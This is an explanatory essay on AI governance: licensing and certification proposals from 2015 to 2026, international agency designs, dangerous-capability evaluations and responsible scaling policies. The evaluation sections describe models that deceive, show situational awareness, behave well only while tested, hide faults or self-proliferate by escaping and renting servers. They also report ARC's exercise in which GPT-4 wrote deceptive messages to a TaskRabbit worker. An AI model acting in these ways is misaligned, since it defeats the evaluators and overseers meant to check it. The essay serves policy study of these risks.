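Auditors can report that a model is dangerous but lack the authority to keep it off the market. In May 2023 several technology executives asked governments to take on that authority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Six days later OpenAI also called for an international inspectorate. These became the most publicised proposals of the year, partly because the companies were asking for limits on their own products.

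Lawyers had been designing approval schemes for AI since 2015, and the 2023 proposals for international agencies drew on nuclear diplomacy from 1946.

### Four earlier approval schemes

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, posted *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* as a working paper in May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it the next year. Scherer thought that courts would react too slowly to a fast-changing technology, because nobody can sue until harm has happened, and that legislators lacked the expertise to judge particular systems. Scherer therefore proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but have no power to ban uncertified ones.

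The incentive to apply for certification would come from liability law. If a certified AI system caused harm, the victim would have to prove that somebody had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. If the system was uncertified, the victim could recover full damages, without proving negligence, from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated it. That company would then have to recover the other companies' shares itself, which would discourage retailers from stocking uncertified products. MeriTalk describes a later scheme with a similar incentive, in which a voluntary certificate would help a developer show in a negligence case that it had met the expected standard of care.

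Applicants would submit their source code and test results, and the agency's staff would run their own tests to assess the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and how people could keep control of it. Developers who followed the agency's rules would not face strict liability during testing. Scherer suggested that these rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above a certain computing power. He suggested the computing limit eight years before the 2023 interest in compute, but he gave no figure, and the limit would have applied to the power of the system being tested rather than the total computation in a training run.

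Liability deters companies less when the possible harm exceeds what they can pay. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. The agency Scherer proposed would run a fund to compensate victims when the makers of a certified system could not pay, but the fund would not make developers more careful. Scherer accepted that a catastrophic risk might call for something as strict as American drug approval.

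Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, proposed that stricter model in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. Tutt's proposed agency would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone sold or distributed them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and had satisfactory measures against misuse. Most software would need no review. Tutt sketched a five-step scale, from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can repeatedly improve themselves, and wanted the agency to concentrate on the most opaque and dangerous types.

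Tutt used the FDA's history to argue for acting early. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial medicine in a poisonous liquid and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before they were sold. Tutt wanted an agency for algorithms to be in place before a comparable disaster.

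Tutt's sample standards show how much evidence such an agency might need. One would require 95% confidence that a self-driving car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly 1.13, the probability of driving *m* miles without a fatal accident would be about e^(−1.13*m*/100,000,000). That probability falls to 5% at roughly 265 million miles, so an applicant would have to drive at least that far without a fatal accident to meet the standard.

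A general-purpose language model lacks the agreed unit of harm and clear purpose that cars have, since people use the same product to write poems, software and medical questions. An agency that approves algorithms "for their intended use" would have to decide which of the model's many uses to test. Approval before sale would also come too late for the highest category on Tutt's scale, because a system that can improve itself might do harm while still in the laboratory.

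Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, doubted that government agencies alone could keep up with the industry. They pointed out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 financial year, when the whole budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. Jack Clark was still at OpenAI when the paper first appeared in December 2019, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, was also affiliated with the company. Their answer was to create a market in regulation:

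1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The regulator monitors the company and can impose requirements or collect fines.
5. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

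Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they could not compete by being lenient, because a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. Officials would also find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies.

The obvious danger is that a regulator's income comes from the companies it regulates. Clark and Hadfield cited credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning. They expected competitors to report cheating and governments to punish it, but conceded that such a market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. Their example was commercial drones, where regulators could have many customers. Frontier AI in 2023 was much closer to the case with two or three developers.

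After ChatGPT's release, Hadfield and Clark revised the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published the final version in 2026. The revised proposal puts more weight on what they call a democratic deficit, in which governments leave decisions about fairness and acceptable risk to private standards bodies whose work the public can barely see. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by the summer of 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the documents.

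The fourth scheme was certification in general. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines this as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. A certificate is most useful for what the paper calls Potemkin attributes, which outsiders cannot detect however long they use a product. For example, a customer may eventually notice that a system is unreliable, but cannot tell how thoroughly the company tested it before launch.

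According to the management research that Cihon and colleagues reviewed, certification can fail in two ways: a company may get the certificate without meeting the criteria, or it may meet them without achieving the goal because the criteria were wrong. The first failure is less likely if independent assessors return regularly and gather their own evidence, and if losing the certificate is expensive. The second is harder to prevent when nobody knows which criteria make an AI system safe.

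Demand for certification was also uncertain. In the summer of 2020, Malta launched a government certificate for AI systems, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors. Nobody had applied by the time Cihon and colleagues wrote. A voluntary scheme needs customers who care about the certificate, which is an argument for making certification compulsory.

### The licences proposed in 2023

At the May hearing Altman asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him. The agency could also take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked the same hearing for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

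Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman within days. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a blueprint dated 25 May, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Licensing data centres would give regulators a physical place to inspect, but it would also suit Microsoft, which already owned some of the world's largest.

Altman's word "effort" could mean a company, a training run or a finished product, and a licensing rule would work differently for each. Luke Muehlhauser's April list of policy ideas had been clearer, calling for a licence to *develop* frontier models.

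In July, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, a developer would have to meet safety standards before releasing a model widely and keep meeting them afterwards. They thought this might not be enough for a model that could cause large-scale harm, for three reasons. Thieves could steal the model before its release. Companies also let their own staff and paid testers use models early, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release its best model, but instead use it to invent things to sell.

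A development licence would deal with these cases. To get one, a company might need to protect adequately against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents outside AI. American engineers need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

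| Scheme | Who approves | What needs approval | Consequence of going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with liability benefits (2016) | Public agency | AI systems for sale | Legal to sell, but with strict liability |
| Approval before sale (2017) | Public agency | Complex, dangerous algorithms | Illegal to sell or distribute |
| Regulatory market (2019) | Private regulators under government licence | The practices of AI companies | Breach of the duty to hire a regulator |
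| Certification (2021) | Public or private certifiers | Products, processes, people or organisations | Depends on whether the scheme is compulsory |
| Licence to deploy (2023) | Government | Wide release of a frontier model | Illegal to release widely |
| Licence to develop (2023) | Government | Development of a frontier model | Illegal to develop |

The white paper was much more hesitant about licensing than Altman had been. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, tests of whether developers met them, and expert staff. Premature rules might entrench bad practices or slow safety research.

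Toner and Fist drew a similar conclusion from their workshops that summer. They judged that licences to train frontier models would be hard to implement at the time, because risk management was immature, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules would push developers to build systems the rules did not cover. They preferred to start with a register of large models, run by an office that could gradually acquire the knowledge a licensing authority would need.

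Licensing deployment was already an old idea by then. The white paper cites a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

None of the four schemes would have required a company to get the government's permission before training a model, although some came close to licensing development. Cihon and colleagues suggested certifying AI research programmes, because people might be powerless to correct a system of human-level intelligence once it existed, but they did not make a certificate a condition of doing research. They also mentioned proposals for boards to oversee AI research, like those that approve experiments on human subjects. Scherer's rules would have restricted how developers tested their systems, but only as a condition of legal protection. Tutt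 recounted how Congress tightened control over drug trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects, but his own proposal required approval only for distribution and sale.

Legal scholars might have worked out such a licence if more of them had been interested. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that legal scholarship had said little about regulating AI as a technology and that computer scientists and technologists dominated the discussion. Scherer and Tutt are clear exceptions, but their two articles are not much to base a licensing statute on.

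### Who gains from a licence

Critics of licensing came from both ends of American politics. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treated licensing as part of an "onslaught" of regulation. The AI Now Institute usually wants tighter control of technology companies, but its *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warned that this style of oversight could lead to "check-box certification", distract from enforcing existing law and create opportunities for regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

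People were suspicious of the companies' motives. If complying with a licence cost $10 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion on training would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank could not afford it for long. Established companies may therefore profit from a rule that costs them money, because it costs their challengers proportionately more.

Supporters answered that a high threshold would exempt small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues added that governments could subsidise those it did not exempt. The threshold would protect start-ups that build modest models, but a start-up that grows would need a licence just as it begins to compete with the leading developers, when they have the most reason to want licences to be hard to get. Subsidies could help if the agency also decided applications quickly.

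To guard against regulatory capture, the white paper suggests involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between roles, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. It also recommends that regulators recruit people who understand the most advanced AI. These aims conflict to some extent, because most of those people work for a handful of companies and may never join the government if they must stay out of the industry for years after leaving it. An agency would probably have to offer very high salaries or accept a shorter waiting period.

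Tutt had addressed the problem in one sentence, arguing that without a strong central agency the likely result was incoherence and inaction. That was a reasonable answer in 2017, when the choice was between one federal agency and many state or specialist ones. In 2023 there were milder options that gave a regulator fewer favors to grant, such as the register that Toner and Fist preferred.

Besides capture by industry, licensing carries the risk that whoever grants licences could refuse them for political reasons. Clear published standards are the main protection against this, so the white paper's call to develop standards first matters for fairness to companies as well as for safety.

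### The case for an international agency

A national licence does not bind a developer in another country. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether the world therefore needed a single AI organisation. A 2018 proposal had already called for an "International Artificial Intelligence Organisation", and in 2019 the three had joined several colleagues in a submission to a United Nations panel calling for specialised intergovernmental agencies. Canada and France also proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019.

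Cihon and colleagues looked for lessons in trade, environmental and other treaties. A central body has more authority than scattered committees, and small countries and charities can afford to attend its meetings. It can also prevent contradictions between policies. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

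Central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI could change a great deal in that time. A central body may also be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one place to go, although powerful countries and companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of a decentralized system.

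The hardest choice in designing a treaty is between broad membership and strict duties, because strict duties will put off some of the countries that matter most, while terms everybody can accept will probably be weak. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, since it would block better attempts. They recommended watching whether existing institutions could coordinate on their own.

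They were deliberately neutral about what an agency should control, but their examples included very capable AI and large-scale computing hardware. The 2021 certification paper went slightly further. It suggested that if governments themselves built extremely advanced AI, an international certification regime might have a role, perhaps like those that verify treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

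Also in 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* examined the most ambitious precedent, a plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and would license and inspect the others. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first and refused to surrender its veto over punishments, and the talks failed.

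Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical international control of a frightening new technology can gain broad support, but that the support may be tenuous or cynical. They also found that secrecy may hinder efforts at control, and that technical experts may have a lot of influence if they understand politics. They described the policymaking they studied as more muddling through than grand strategy. Their history is useful to anyone planning an AI agency, though it does not provide a design for one.

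In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover projects above some level of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models.

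The last of these powers goes well beyond the IAEA's, since national governments license nuclear power stations. An agency that could restrict deployment would be closer to the authority Baruch proposed, which the great powers rejected. The comparison with the IAEA made the proposal sound more achievable than it was. OpenAI did suggest a gradual approach, with companies adopting some of the requirements voluntarily before individual countries made them law.

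Two papers that summer worked out alternatives. In July Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

- **A commission** would establish what experts agree on about the risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- **A governance organisation** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did.
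- **A collaborative** would develop advanced AI or buy access to it, so that poorer countries could benefit.
- **A safety project** would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to study safety, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

Under this split, no single institution has to both promote and police AI. Governments could also set up the commission, which threatens nobody, before agreeing on the rest.

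*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in August by Robert Trager and colleagues, addresses enforcement by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Experts would agree on minimum standards. Each government would write them into law and license or inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that the government was doing so. Certified countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. International bodies already audit how governments supervise airlines, ships and banks in roughly this way.

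This design addresses part of the breadth and depth problem, because countries face a penalty for staying out. It also keeps international inspectors away from companies' secrets. But the strength of the penalty depends on who joins first. Losing access to American chips and markets would hurt a small country, while the United States could probably ignore a similar threat from everyone else for years. The proposal therefore still needs at least one of the leading AI powers to want it, as Baruch's did. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which avoids one obstacle but leaves some of the most dangerous uses uncovered.

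### Approval and agreement in 2026

The United States has since developed something like a licensing system without passing a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an article in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system and discussed its many open questions.

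This arrangement gives officials the strongest power of a licence, that of keeping a model off the market, but it meets few of the preconditions that Anderljung and colleagues set. They wanted public standards first, whereas *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot design a model to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was based on safety, trade policy or a grudge. Because the export controls apply to a model that already exists, the arrangement is also closer to a licence to deploy than to a licence to develop.

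Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more explicit system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

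A power to block training is the closest thing to the 2023 development licence that a leading company's chief executive has supported. Under a blocking power, a company could train unless officials stopped it, whereas a licence would require their approval first, so delay or a shortage of staff at the agency would favour the company. The evaluators inside the companies would matter a great deal, because officials can only block a training run that they know about and understand.

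David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Critics made the same objection in 2023, and Anthropic stands to gain if new rules burden smaller rivals. But the accusation is harder to apply after the events of June. Anthropic had just lost its best models for nearly three weeks under an informal system, and it could want a statute simply because it would be more predictable.

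International plans have become more modest. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could apply these principles through their own institutions, and the announcement did not propose an inspectorate or trade penalties.

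Britain has chosen breadth over depth, in the terms Cihon and colleagues used. That is a sensible first step if the countries that sign go on to pass laws, but it could also delay those laws. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so slow diplomacy may now hold up regulation in Britain.

A licence to deploy frontier models is *restated*, since in 2017 Tutt had proposed government approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer. A licence to develop them is *new*, although certificates and review boards for AI research were close precedents. The call for an international AI agency is *restated* from at least 2018, and OpenAI *extended* it by adding powers to inspect and restrict the largest projects. Certifying countries and enforcing the certificates through trade is *new* in AI, though it borrows parts from aviation,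 shipping and finance. The preparation view holds for the institutions, which scholars had compared in some detail. It is much weaker for the safety standards that a national licensing office or an international inspector would need to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

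## Dangerous-capability tests and conditional pauses

A licensing office would need a way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and at the start of 2023 there was no agreed method. That May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, described the tests they thought developers and regulators would need. Shevlane, who had written about structured access, was by then at Google DeepMind, and his 20 co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September Anthropic promised to stop training its models if tests showed they were becoming too dangerous for its safeguards. These tests and Anthropic's promise look the least like older work of any of the 2023 ideas.

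### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers already tested models for bias, toxic language and false statements. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dangerous-capability evaluation would show whether a model can cause such harm. An alignment evaluation would show its propensity to do so, for example whether it seeks power or resists shutdown.

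Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. A model capable of self-proliferation could escape from its developer's computers, earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself.

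"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023) suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This approach relies mainly on capability tests, which is sensible because alignment is harder to test. For example, a model's written statement that it does not mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

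The results would feed into decisions at several points:

- **Training.** Developers would test smaller models first, forecast what the larger one could do, and repeat the tests while it trained. A worrying result could justify delaying or pausing the run. The developer could then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.
- **Release.** Developers would widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulated, and keep testing afterwards. They might also have to test a model before their own engineers used it to write code.
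- **Security.** Developers would protect a risky model against thieves and disloyal staff, and protect their own systems against the model.
- **Reporting.** Developers would tell regulators, outside researchers and sometimes competitors what they had found.

The practical advice includes having other work ready for a developer's chips in case a run stops, and not promising customers a particular model by a particular date. In a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run, a requirement similar to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in July.

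Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged the limits of testing. Testers may not think of every way a model could cause disaster, and a model may have abilities that nobody knows how to bring out. A model with situational awareness could behave well only during the test. If developers train a model to pass, the test stops measuring risk, much as Volkswagen's cars did well in emissions tests but not on the road. A developer that never trains on the tests but keeps discarding models that fail them might still select for models that hide their faults.

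They wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause training, but did not specify which results would qualify or which safeguards would allow training to resume.

### A promise to stop

ARC Evals, the testing team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, developed the responsible scaling policy to try to fill this gap. The team became independent as METR in December 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, proposed that each developer state in advance what level of capability it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would stop.

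A good policy would name the dangerous capabilities that set the limit, the protections in place, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limit, and how outsiders could check that the developer kept its word. For example, a developer might find that its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent users from getting this help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as possible and avoid building more models with the same ability until its security improved.

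METR hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a halt if the tests found a dangerous capability, while those who thought the fears exaggerated could expect development to continue. METR acknowledged that the compromise depends on accurate tests. The October 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right* also supported the approach, calling it "evaluation-gated scaling" and describing it as more concrete than the general calls for a pause. Other readers worried that companies' promises would displace regulation or an immediate global pause, and METR revised its page that month to say that the promises were not a good substitute for either.

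Anthropic (2023) had published its own version on 19 September, a week before METR's page, and credited the framework to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A program that only plays chess is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much beyond what a search engine provides. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of the British government's call for such policies, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the framework.

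### ASL-3 step by step

A model reached Anthropic's ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could succeed at half of a set of tasks chosen to reveal early signs of self-replication. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training, because someone who stole the model could afford that much and could use it to remove the model's refusals of harmful requests.

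Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security good enough that terrorists and criminal groups were unlikely to steal the weights and governments could do so only at great expense. It could deploy the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each type of threat without getting seriously useful help from it. Anthropic would also monitor use automatically and keep records for at least 30 days.

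The tests would take place every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. They were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of six times the effective compute. If the warning first becomes detectable at an amount *T*, the danger begins at 6*T*. In the worst case, Anthropic tests just below *T* and finds nothing. The next test, just below 4*T*, gives the warning while effective compute can still grow by about half before reaching 6*T*.

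What happened next would depend on the safeguards:

1. If the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training.
2. If it was not ready, Anthropic would pause and check whether the test had been too sensitive.
3. If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write a better one, amend the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place.
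5. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

The sixfold margin was a guess, and abilities can grow less smoothly than it allows for. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had noted that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time, while the version with 175 billion did so 80% of the time. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 13 times as much compute. A developer that tested after every fourfold increase in compute would have tested only once between the two.

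The tests were also very new. When ARC Evals published its first report on self-replication in August 2023, it called the work a pilot study. Anthropic compared the process of defining its safety levels to building an aeroplane while flying it. It had not yet defined ASL-4 and promised only to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

Both texts included an exception in case others raced ahead. METR would let a developer continue if its rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including advocating intensively for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's narrower exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments.

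Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett addressed the problem of rivals more directly that autumn in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, a developer whose model failed a dangerous-capability test would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they understood the danger and had adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which relied respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal duty.

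A joint pause removes much of the advantage that a rival gains when one company stops alone. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, as Alaga and Schuett emphasised. The notification could also backfire. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a company may learn from a rival's test results that it is falling behind, and neglect safety to catch up. A law or a shared auditor would reduce this temptation more than public pressure could.

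### Five earlier sources

The oldest conditional promise from a leading developer was in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

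The 2023 promise took its form from the Charter, in which OpenAI named in advance the circumstances in which it would give up its own plans. But the trigger was a rival's progress, not the result of any test of OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI was in the lead, the clause required nothing, however dangerous its models were. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause in February 2023 as a way of keeping the company's incentives in line with good outcomes.

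One method for dangerous-capability tests came from red teaming, which Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as one of ten mechanisms for checking developers' claims. Anthropic tried it on a large scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), recruiting 324 online workers to try to make chatbots say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and collecting 38,961 attempts. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

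These attacks tested whether someone could get a harmful answer, not how much harm a capable person could do with it. The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. An ordinary person can recognise an insult but probably cannot tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. For ASL-3, Anthropic replaced the workers with specialists and added tests of what the model could do without its safety training.

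The reason for testing repeatedly came from the earlier 2022 paper on predictability by Deep Ganguli's team at Anthropic, which described what the white paper later called the unexpected capabilities problem. Ganguli's team asked for better red teaming, tests that search for unknown abilities as well as measuring familiar ones, and research into whether anything predicts a sudden jump. Their recommendations are very close to the first half of what Shevlane's group proposed, but include no list of catastrophic capabilities, no threshold and no duty to stop.

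ARC's tests of GPT-4 were the first prominent search for one of those capabilities before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company had been testing the model since August 2022, with help from more than 50 outside experts. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at doing so on its own. In one exercise, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

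The exercise showed that a developer would let outsiders run this sort of test on an unreleased model. But ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so it may have underestimated what a determined thief could make the model do. OpenAI also had not announced what it would do if the model succeeded. The tests are a borderline case of pre-2023 work, since OpenAI's testing began before ChatGPT's release but the public learned of ARC's part only in March 2023.

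Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms must have stricter containment, and a laboratory without it may not work with them. But a biologist usually knows which organism they are handling, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it. Anthropic also could not specify the containment its higher levels would need, because they were for systems that nobody had built, while even the highest biosafety level covers known pathogens.

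### Fifty out of fifty-one

By May 2023, specialists seemed to agree on much of this. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though people could choose more than one category.

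Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before release, and the same number supported dangerous-capability evaluations. Nobody disagreed with either statement. Support for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities was also high, averaging 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. Company staff supported it less than the others did (1.4 against 1.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

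The survey largely measured support for the proposals among the people writing them. That is a simpler explanation for such strong agreement within two months of GPT-4's release than years of earlier discussion. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise and availability, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who allowed their names to appear, seven co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which came out the same month, and that paper thanks another five for comments or discussion. The list also includes Jason Matheny, Luke Muehlhauser and Gillian Hadfield, who had all published proposals of their own.

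The choice of whom to invite biased the result more than the 41 missing replies did. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had rejected dangerous-capability tests, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still have supported them.

The statements were also short and general, which made them easy to agree with. Schuett and colleagues suspected that more specific ones would have received less agreement. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey. On average, 85% of them agreed with each statement, which makes the 98% less remarkable.

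The pattern of answers is another reason for doubt. Third-party audits had been discussed in detail since at least 2020, while tests for catastrophic capabilities had barely begun, yet each got 98% agreement. If agreement reflected earlier groundwork, audits should have scored higher. The survey is good evidence that a small community shared an outlook by the spring of 2023, but little evidence of whether anyone had worked out the details. Schuett and colleagues listed as open questions what a company should do after finding a dangerous capability and whether a coordinated pause was feasible.

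### What became of the promises

California's SB 53 made part of the 2023 idea compulsory in January 2026. It requires developers that exceed its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it considers both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

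The law makes a voluntary document enforceable, but each company still chooses its own thresholds, and none has to promise to pause. A company can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The European code of practice comes closer to a conditional pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves.

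The companies' own promises have weakened. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The April edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a safety roadmap and risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

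Outside review could improve on Anthropic's 2023 policy, which relied mainly on the company's own board and staff for enforcement. But a risk report does not oblige anyone to stop. The original promise to stop was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it while competition was intense.

OpenAI moved in the same direction that April. Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company's new statement of principles does not mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI does expect that it may need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Both companies now put more emphasis on what developers should do together and less on what each would do alone. This is a reasonable response to competition from rivals, but it gives no developer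 a duty to pause first, and a joint pause still needs the agreement that Alaga and Schuett were trying to design.

### Whether the tests still work

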